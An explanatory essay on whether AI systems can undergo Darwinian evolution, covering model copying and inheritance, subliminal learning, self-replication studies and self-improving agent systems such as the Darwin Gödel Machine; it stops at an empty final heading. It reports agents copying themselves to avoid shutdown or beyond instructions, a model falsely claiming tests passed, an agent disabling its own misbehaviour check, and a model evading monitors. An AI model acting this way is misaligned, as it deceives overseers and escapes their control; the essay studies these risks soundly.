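# Evolvable AI: the risks of Darwinian evolution in AI systems and what evolutionary biology suggests for managing them

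## What it means for an AI system to evolve

Evolvable AI (eAI) means AI systems whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels defined it this way in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they argue that such systems may soon emerge from current trends in AI and that debates on AI safety have underrated this possibility. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls it inevitable that AI developers will harness evolution.

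The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous. But he argues that people still breed all existing AI systems, and that current techniques do not bring us close to the dangerous kind of evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reply in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems can already copy themselves without permission, and that the stakes are too high to wait until the danger is clearly near.

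### Models and what surrounds them

The AI systems in question are mostly built on large language models. These are programs that take in text, called the prompt, and assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends, so the same numbers process every request and only the prompt differs. A well-chosen prompt can greatly change what a model does without altering its weights.

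An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that someone trains for a particular task and adds to a model's frozen weights, which changes the model's computation. If the original weights are θ, the adapted model runs on θ + Δθ. Fine-tuning means any further training of a finished model, with or without an adapter. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act: instructions, a memory of earlier work, tools such as a web browser, and a loop that calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. Otherwise the company keeps the weights and sells access to the model.

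Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list parts of an agent that may persist from one instance to another: prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies. Any of these can differ from one copy to the next. Rana and Singh propose that safety assessors ask whether a deployment can "become a lineage". A variant is a version that differs from others in ways its copies inherit, and a lineage is a variant together with everything that people or programs copy or derive from it. So an agent could in principle evolve while the model inside it stays frozen, if its instructions and memory changed and spread.

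### The three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's account of evolution by natural selection to three principles: individuals in a population differ, individuals that differ survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. The three principles are usually shortened to variation, differential fitness and heredity.

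A Darwinian process can occur in any material that can sustain replication, hereditary variation and selection, so it does not require genes or cells. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* makes this point and applies it to patterns of neural activity.

Lewontin restated the conditions in 1985 and called them "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. The later wording requires that traits be heritable and that variants leave different numbers of offspring. Read loosely, it includes cases where nothing is under selection. Suppose fine-tuned models inherit their writing style from their parents, and some models have many more descendants than others only because their makers uploaded them on a busy day. This meets both conditions, yet no style has an advantage. For selection to occur, the inherited differences must be among the causes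 of the difference in copying. The 1970 wording comes closer to capturing this because it requires fitness itself to be heritable.

Fitness here means the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves in a given environment. A mediocre model that is free to download and runs on a laptop may leave thousands of descendants, which would make it fitter than an excellent model that leaves none because its developer keeps it on one locked server. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes some heritable traits leave more copies than others. Examples include a benchmark on which developers compete, the price of computing, and a filter that removes certain kinds of output.

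Chance also changes populations, a process biologists call drift. If two adapters work equally well and a popular tutorial happens to use one of them, that adapter and its traits spread, although none of those traits caused its success. Drift is strongest when few variants become parents, for the same reason that the share of heads usually strays further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

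Some theorists would drop even the requirement of reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve without its members reproducing, if their interactions with the environment change the mix of variants over time. By that definition, a set of deployed models would evolve just because companies retired the unpopular ones. The older definition, which requires reproduction, is more useful here because the debate over evolvable AI is about things that multiply.

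### Training one model, selecting among many

Training adjusts the weights of a single model. A computer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. Each setting of the weights overwrites the one before, so nothing reproduces and no variant loses out to a rival. People often describe training as if it were evolution, and most of the confusion about evolving AI starts there.

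*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) classes training as "developmental optimisation", which corresponds to an animal growing up. On this account, the things that can evolve are whole trained models and their lineages. Developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon these models, or distil them into successors by training new models to imitate their outputs. Reproduction is fine-tuning, distillation or the training of a next generation, and mutation is a change of architecture, data or training method.

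Dalla Riva sets four requirements for such a population to count as Darwinian. First, descendants must inherit substantial structure from their parents, whether weights, training recipe or dataset. Second, lineages must vary through inherited modifications. Third, the chance that developers copy a lineage, keep it or build on it must rise with its expected success in deployment. Fourth, that success must depend on the performance of the whole model. The third requirement needs the most scrutiny, because Dalla Riva equates fitness with performance across many benchmarks. This is a modelling assumption about what developers reward, and it fails where licence terms or marketing decide which models people build on.

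One of Dalla Riva's experiments shows training and selection working side by side. Tiny language models learned from source code in Lisp, a programming language that uses nested brackets to mark structure. Each model had a heritable number α, between 0 and 1, that set how much of its training text was code with the brackets left in. At α = 0, it saw the same code with all brackets removed. Every model trained only to predict the next symbol, without being told which code was well formed. Dalla Riva then measured how much better each model predicted correctly bracketed code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models with α = 0 scored −0.002, so they predicted both about equally well. The score was 0.46 at α = 0.1 and 0.78 at α = 1.

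Selection came from the bracket test. Models that scored better on it were more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherited the recipe. Over 25 generations, the average α rose unevenly from 0.47 to 0.89. Gradient descent did all the learning inside each model but did not influence which recipes became common. That depended on the bracket test, which was not any model's training objective. Commercial developers similarly train models largely to predict text, then keep the ones that do well on benchmarks and with users.

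The experiment shows that the mechanism works when someone deliberately builds it. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in these laboratory populations than in commercial markets. In a market, a model's value can depend heavily on which rivals are present, the tasks that matter change quickly, and engineers may change the goal partway through.

One objection to treating whole models as the units of selection comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes in *What Does AI Want?*. Drexler's view is that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". This seems right about how laboratories search for better designs, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because developers also drop entire models and build on others. When they do, they carry over everything in the chosen model's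 weights, including traits that nobody tested for.

### Three cases

A single model partway through training is not evolving in the Darwinian sense. Its weights change from day to day while remaining similar, but only one version exists at a time, and each version has exactly one successor. Selection needs coexisting variants that differ in fitness. If the developer saved ten versions, continued training from the best two and deleted the rest, that would be selection, with the saved versions as the population.

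A family of fine-tuned models can meet all three conditions for Darwinian evolution: variation, inheritance, and inherited differences that affect reproduction. Suppose a company releases a model with open weights and a hundred developers each fine-tune a copy. The copies now differ, and anyone who fine-tunes one of them further starts from its weights, so the differences carry over. If people prefer to build on versions that refuse fewer requests, then that heritable trait affects how many descendants a version leaves, and it will become more common. The conditions are met only to the extent that inherited traits explain people's preference, which is an empirical question.

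The third case is a program that copies itself. If every copy is perfect, the program has heredity but no variation, so it will not evolve however fast it spreads. The mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine shows how variation can be inherited. As *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains, the machine has three core parts that carry out its reproduction, a blueprint of the whole, and room for an extra module, D, that does something else. A random change to the blueprint that damages the core produces a machine that cannot reproduce. A change that affects only D passes to all descendants, and if it helps them survive or copy themselves, selection can begin. A self-copying program meets all three conditions if it makes occasional heritable errors and its copies compete for limited memory and processor time. The biologist Tom Ray's digital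 world Tierra, which *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes, worked this way.

An AI system therefore does not evolve merely by copying itself onto another machine. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They grant that this copying did not result from evolution, but claim that it makes evolution possible.

### Who chooses, and who makes the copies

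Boudry accepts that AI development under human direction already meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, as dog breeding does. The argument is therefore mainly about who controls AI's evolution, not whether AI can evolve. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had earlier made a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

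The definition of the breeder scenario combines selection and reproduction, but people can control one without controlling the other. House cats are an example. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats control over reproduction as the mark of domestication and counts cats as only partly domesticated, since most of them roam unsupervised. In robotics, A.E. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, distinguishes four types of system by whether people assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction.

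In Eiben's Type 1, for example, engineers breed robots for a rainforest in a mock-up garden, stop when one performs well, and manufacture it. In Type 4, robots on a distant planet might build their own successors from local materials and keep adapting without human oversight. Even then, Eiben suggests, designers could set part of the standard for selection beforehand by programming the robots to prefer mates that perform their tasks well.

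The difference between setting a criterion of success and applying it is important for software, because a script can do all the selecting on someone's behalf. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, an automatic loop scores the agents. Müller and colleagues see the system as "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that its human designers chose the coding tests that an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends on, and his argument is stronger on this point. Eiben's table is more useful for AI if its columns record who sets the criterion, regardless of who or what applies it.

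| | People set the criterion | The environment sets it |
|---|---|---|
| People make the copies | Type 1: a company fine-tunes whichever of its models scores best | Type 2: spammers install many versions of a bot and copy whichever ones a filter fails to catch |
| Systems make the copies | Type 3: the Darwin Gödel Machine | Type 4: self-copying programs at large on the internet |

The breeder scenario proper is Type 1, and the ecosystem scenario is Type 4. Most of the disagreement is about the top row. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that open-weight models are easy to copy and that many selectors shape their fitness, so the situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of people with different aims produced the dog breeds and medieval crop varieties without a central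 programme. In his view, even a criminal who selects for offensive ability is breeding for a trait he wants.

That answer works well for traits that somebody wants, but less well for the spammers. They want bots that survive, but the filter determines which features let a bot survive, and the spammers may never learn what those features are. A crowd of breeders also lacks a single breeder's power to halt the breeding. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and if it stops fine-tuning them, others can continue.

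## How AI systems are copied and what the copies inherit

Anyone with enough disk space can make an identical copy of a published model by downloading the files that contain its weights. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes, and one with 123 billion takes up about 246. Either fits on an ordinary external drive.

Running a copy costs much more than storing it. A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), to answer at a useful speed. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave each copy in their experiments a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, though they note that a model with 14 billion weights can run on a mid-range personal computer. A file of weights on a disk is a little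 like a seed without soil, because it does nothing until it has hardware to run on. Copies compete mainly for computing power, because disk space is cheap.

If a model is closed, only its developer can copy the weights, normally from one of its own servers to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable released model, reports that OpenAI encrypts saved versions of the weights and restricts access to them. Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models because an agent built on a closed model can copy its own instructions and code but not the model it depends on. If the developer shut down its server, the agent and its copy would both stop.

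Adapters are far smaller. The common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a table of weights W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W = W₀ + s·BA

Here s is a scaling constant, B has as many rows as W₀, A has as many columns as W₀, and the two share a small inner dimension r, called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 stores 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the table. Whoever trains an adapter can upload it for others to load onto their own copies of the model. An adapter works properly only on the model it was trained for, so people stop using it when they stop using that model.

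The other parts of an agent are mostly text. People paste prompts from one project into another and download agent code from public collections, and an agent that can write files can do both itself. None of this copying needs a GPU. The agent that Pan and colleagues built kept everything in one folder: the weights, a file with the prompt, a file of tools, the main loop and a memory module. The module stored the conversation as a list and dropped the oldest entries when the list grew too long for the model. A copy of that folder would include the memory module but probably not the stored conversation, unless some program had saved it to a file. Tool code copies exactly, but a tool that relies on a paid account or a password won't work for a copy that lacks it.

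### The error threshold

Living things copy their genes with occasional errors, and this limits how much information they can pass on. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose a sequence has L symbols, copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u, and the best sequence multiplies σ times as fast as its competitors. A copy has no errors at all with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The best sequence therefore produces perfect copies at σe^(−uL) times the rate at which its competitors multiply. It persists only if that number is greater than 1, which means

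L < ln(σ)/u

With σ = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. A longer sequence disappears among its own miscopied descendants even though it multiplies ten times as fast as they do. A greater advantage helps little because the limit depends only on its logarithm, so a sequence that multiplied a hundred times as fast could be only twice as long. Copying ten times as accurately would raise the limit tenfold, to about 23,000 symbols. The formula assumes that any error destroys the whole advantage and that no later error repairs it. Symbols that can change without effect do not count towards L.

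A model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, consists of 224 billion binary digits. If every digit mattered and σ were again 10, copying could get no more than about one digit in 100 billion wrong. Computers can do much better than this by using a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the original file and again from the copy. If the two numbers differ, the program copies the file again. With a good checksum, the chance of an unnoticed error is so small that u is effectively zero. The limit on length then disappears, and even the thousandth copy in a chain of copies is the same as the original.

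Exact copying also rules out the copying errors that create variation in living things, so new variants have to come from people or programs that modify the copies. Rana and Singh list rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, the creation of new tools and self-modification as ways this can happen. Unlike mutations, such changes usually have a purpose. Most mutations that affect an organism harm it, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model on legal documents will probably get a model that is better at legal work. The side effects are less predictable, and descendants inherit them too. For example, the same training may change how the model handles medical questions.

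Copying stops being exact when a model rewords the material. Suppose an agent summarises its instructions for a successor instead of copying the file, and each rewording spoils one important word in a thousand. By Eigen's error threshold, instructions with more than about 2,300 important words would decay over the generations, even if agents with the intact version multiplied ten times as fast as the others. Copying the file word for word avoids this decay.

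### Inheriting what a system has learned

A pianist's child has to learn the piano from scratch because, in most animals, eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells, and what the rest of the body learns does not reach them. AI systems have no such separation, because training changes the same weights that people copy. If a model learns a programming language through fine-tuning, every later copy can use the language without further training.

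An agent can also pass on what it has learned without any change to its weights. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents while it works. The system can combine these revisions with updates to the model itself. A copy made after a long run could start with everything the agent saved during that run.

Some organisms inherit acquired changes too. Many bacteria store fragments of DNA from viruses that have infected them and pass the resulting immunity to their daughter cells. Bacteria need special molecular machinery to do this, but AI systems need only a saved file. A useful discovery or a bad habit can reach every copy as quickly as the file can be sent, with no need for the right mutation to appear and spread over many generations.

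However, a copy can inherit only what a program has saved. Anything a frozen model works out in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software records it. An agent's designers therefore decide how much of its experience its copies can inherit when they decide what it may write to storage.

### Transfer between lineages

Bacteria also pick up genes from neighbours that are not their parents, sometimes from other species. Biologists call this horizontal transfer. It is rare in animals but easy with AI systems, where it can happen in two main ways.

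Model merging combines the weights of finished models. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model, with weights θ₀, to produce θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₀ + Δ₂. Anyone with both can average them to get θ₀ + ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂), which may have some of the abilities of each. Averaging takes simple arithmetic and no training, so a computer with enough RAM can do it without a GPU. The models must have the same structure, and they usually need a recent common ancestor, because two models trained from scratch store similar abilities in different places. Even when the models are closely related, their changes may interfere and make the merged model worse than either parent. Rana and Singh report that Müller and colleagues regard adapters, fine-tuned versions and merges as the genetic material of AI.

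Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, costs more than copying the weights because someone has to generate the outputs and train the student. But the student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different structure. Keeping a commercial model's weights closed doesn't prevent distillation, because a competitor can still collect the model's answers and train on them.

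The ancestry of AI models is a network whose branches can rejoin, and a trait can persist after the lineage it arose in has ended. If a company deletes a model that has already been distilled into other models, those models still have some of its behaviors.

### Hidden traits in training data

In experiments, a student model sometimes picks up more from its teacher than the teacher's answers show, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their experiment under many conditions. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, kept 10,000 of the rest, and trained a student on them with an adapter. They then asked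 the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and counted how often it named the teacher's animal.

With Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose in one setting from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the student had trained only on numbers. One hypothesis, which Nief and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues, is that a model's weights link unrelated pieces of text, so that making one more likely also makes others more likely. A preference for wolves would then slightly change which digits the teacher produces, and a student trained to match those digits would become more likely to mention wolves. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they excluded from training the digits on which teacher and student disagreed.

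The effect was fragile. The 50.4% figure came from a rank-32 adapter. At rank 2 the share fell to 1.0%, and at rank 512 it was 10.3%, close to its starting value. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. A love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and another open-weight model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

The surrounding text mattered just as much. In one test, the student was trained with a standing instruction that introduced it as ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that instruction and in 0.9% with Qwen's usual instruction.

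Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of adapter settings and context, and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. The evidence supports this for the open-weight models they tested, but it is less clear that the conclusion holds for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Adapters are also a common way to fine-tune, so an effect limited to them could still matter. The dependence on context makes a hidden trait less likely to appear, but also easier to miss. A safety tester who used Qwen's usual instruction would have found almost no sign of a preference that appeared nearly every time under the other instruction.

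### Model collapse

Training on another model's output can also lose information. Suppose one in every thousand of a teacher model's answers contains a certain rare expression, and a student model is trained on only 1,000 of the teacher's answers. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Then the student has no example to learn from, and neither will any model trained only on the student's answers. Rare words, minority dialects and obscure facts disappear first, and each generation is more uniform than the last, a process researchers call model collapse.

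The loss comes from sampling, so it is a form of drift and can happen even when every answer in the sample is a perfect copy. A fairly simple remedy is to keep the original human text in the training data, so that each generation can learn the rare material again from the source. Collapse is a serious threat mainly to a lineage that trains only on its own output, as a line of AI systems cut off from human data might.

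### How well AI systems can copy themselves

People could do the copying in everything described so far. The ecosystem scenario, in which people do not control reproduction, requires systems that can copy themselves without human help. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two agents built on open-weight models had copied themselves. In a larger study the following year, they tested 32 models with ten attempts each. An attempt counted as a success if the agent produced a separate, running copy of itself, with all its functions, on another machine.

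Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and a model with only 14 billion weights succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69). The newest model in the study dates from January 2025, so current models would probably do better.

The set-up made the task much easier than it would be outside a laboratory. Pan and colleagues told each agent to replicate itself, gave it access to its own weights and code and the credentials for the second machine, and did not try to stop it. An ordinary backup program can copy files between two such machines, and computer viruses have spread under far worse conditions for decades. Unlike a backup program, the agents had to work out the steps themselves and deal with obstacles such as missing software. Success at this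 task does not mean that an agent would ever copy itself without being told to.

Müller and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting". That description fits a separate scenario, in which Pan and colleagues report that some agents copied themselves after learning, while working on another task, that someone intended to shut them down. The result of 11 out of 32, however, comes from agents told to replicate. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

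In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the tendency to replicate separately from the ability. They put agents based on 21 models in charge of a simulated online service and did not tell them to replicate. In one task, the service was overloaded and the agent could add copies of itself to share the work. Both Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B solved the problem in all ten trials. Claude added two copies each time, which was enough, while Qwen added 6.6 on average and exceeded what the task required in every trial. Across the study, more than half of the agents showed a marked tendency to make too many copies.

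Instructions reduced replication more in some models than in others. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use more of the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Qwen3-32B, running without its reasoning mode, still replicated in 90% of trials, down from 100%.

Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying an entire AI system, including its weights and code, to other machines without supervision. But in the overload task, the agents only had to have the cluster's own software run more copies of a service, which is routine work for a system administrator. Making too many copies wastes computing power and shows poor judgement, or disobedience if the instructions forbid it, but it is weak evidence that an agent would try to leave the cluster.

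The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to spread across the internet. These skills include obtaining computing power, passing the identity checks of financial services, and keeping access to a machine once a copy is running there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping access.

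The tasks are simplified, and a model in the real world would have to complete several in a row without being caught. If it needed four steps and had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in practice or would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that, according to AISI, there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. This is compatible with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, since adding copies to a managed service is a much weaker sign of danger than trying to spread across the internet.

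Several developers added sections on autonomous replication to their safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The models have also changed since AISI took its measurements. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Those flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about copying. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and a model would need a similar ability to spread unnoticed.

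## How developers already breed AI systems

Developers have used evolution as an engineering method for decades. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions. It makes varied copies of some candidates, scores them, chooses which ones will be parents, and starts again from those parents. Boudry, Müller and colleagues trace the method back to the genetic algorithms of the 1960s.

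Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many connections as possible, but with no triangles and no closed loops of four points. The algorithm can start from random networks, add or remove a few connections, score each network by its number of connections minus a penalty for each forbidden shape, and keep the networks that score best. People decide what the score measures but not which connections change, and they may not understand why the winning network is good.

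Most random changes to computer code break the program. A language model can instead read the parent program and write a change that a programmer might have tried. Each candidate program takes much more computation to produce, but far fewer are useless.

However, language models tend to repeat themselves when they mutate programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models modify a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The older method, which replaces a random part of the program with another random part, did not show this pattern. The programs only steered an agent around a grid, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger programs. But if mutations keep returning to the same few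 forms, a population can run out of new variants to select from, however good the scoring is.

### From evolving prompts to evolving programs

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, used random mutations to build simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, both from 2023, evolved prompts and had a language model write the changes. In EvoPrompt, the model could also combine two parent prompts, as *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes. Promptbreeder also evolved the instructions that told the model how to change a prompt. In 2024, the company Sakana AI applied evolution to model merging. Its algorithm searched for ways to combine existing models and kept those that produced the best-scoring merged models.

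Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts by a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with only thousands of attempts. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. The language model modifies some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best become the parents of the next generation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can keep the population diverse by dividing it into "islands" that evolve separately, or by keeping good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones.

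Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually evolved programs that search for a solution instead of programs that output one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of attempts that each needed little compute.

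The strongest language model was not always the best source of mutations. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price per word was 15 to 30 times lower, so beating the published record cost only a few dollars. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap models' ideas, though worse on average, added variety. But on a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate solutions.

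AlphaEvolve's users influence a run mostly before it begins. *EvoMaestro* (2026) notes that such systems give experts few ways to steer a run in progress. These systems also work only where a program can score the candidates automatically and fairly reliably, and a user who writes the wrong test can get candidates that score well but are useless. Goals in mathematics are usually easy to state, and Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

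The method has spread quickly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has deployed AlphaEvolve-optimised algorithms in critical parts of its infrastructure. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. Its system is a single script that keeps only the best program so far and has a language model propose one change at a time.

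In all these cases, people use AI to evolve something else. AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same while the programs improve, and a better circle packing does not make the model better at writing mutations. The Darwin Gödel Machine differs because the programs it evolves are the agents that write the next generation.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. An agent changes its own code, and the system measures how well the new version works.

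The process starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with higher test scores and fewer working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection, so a mediocre one can still become a parent much later.

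The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The language model does not change. The offspring then attempts ten coding tasks, which check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents get a longer test of 200 tasks. Offspring that can no longer run or edit code never enter the archive, because they could not produce offspring of their own. The rest stay in it permanently, so selection acts on how often agents become parents and not on how long they survive.

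After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired more precise tools for editing files and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best one.

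Language models have probably trained on some of the SWE-bench tasks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But the original and evolved agents used the same model, so this cannot easily explain the difference in their scores. The improvements also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had never been tested on Polyglot during its evolution.

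Both the archive and the self-modification contributed to the agents' improvement. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent, one bad change could hold back every later agent. When they had the original agent write all the changes, early progress soon slowed. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a process that always built on the current best would have abandoned that line. One run took about two weeks, and the whole process ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

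### The agent that gamed its check

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in how the agent used tools. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent that always used its tools and never imitated their use received the maximum score of 2.0.

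Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for example by deleting claims about tools that it had not used. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had disabled the check without solving the problem, by removing the code that wrote the markers despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating happened more often when they left it visible.

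This matters whether or not the agent intended to cheat. Agents with higher scores are more likely to reproduce, so the system would favour the agent with the disabled check over one that had made real progress. The markers were missing from its code, so its offspring would also lack them unless a later change put them back.

### Breeding or a step towards open evolution

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they stress that its exploration also improves its own coding ability. An agent that codes better can write better successors, which dogs and maize cannot do. Boudry points out that people chose the tests and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

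The system's design supports Boudry's argument, because the agents can rewrite their own code but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The disabled check complicates this a little, since people set that criterion too and still got a trait they had explicitly forbidden. But this was a failure of breeding, not yet evolution in an open environment, because the researchers could read the code, discard the agent and write a better test.

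Later systems have given agents more control over how they change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a possible parent by the prospects of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this with gains in several fields. None of these changes would by itself stop people from choosing the goal. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes fully autonomous self-evolution as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

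Zhang and colleagues suggest that in future work the tasks could evolve along with the agents. Boudry's argument would be weaker against such a system, because people would no longer choose each test, and what counted as success could change in ways nobody had planned.

### What agents lose as they improve

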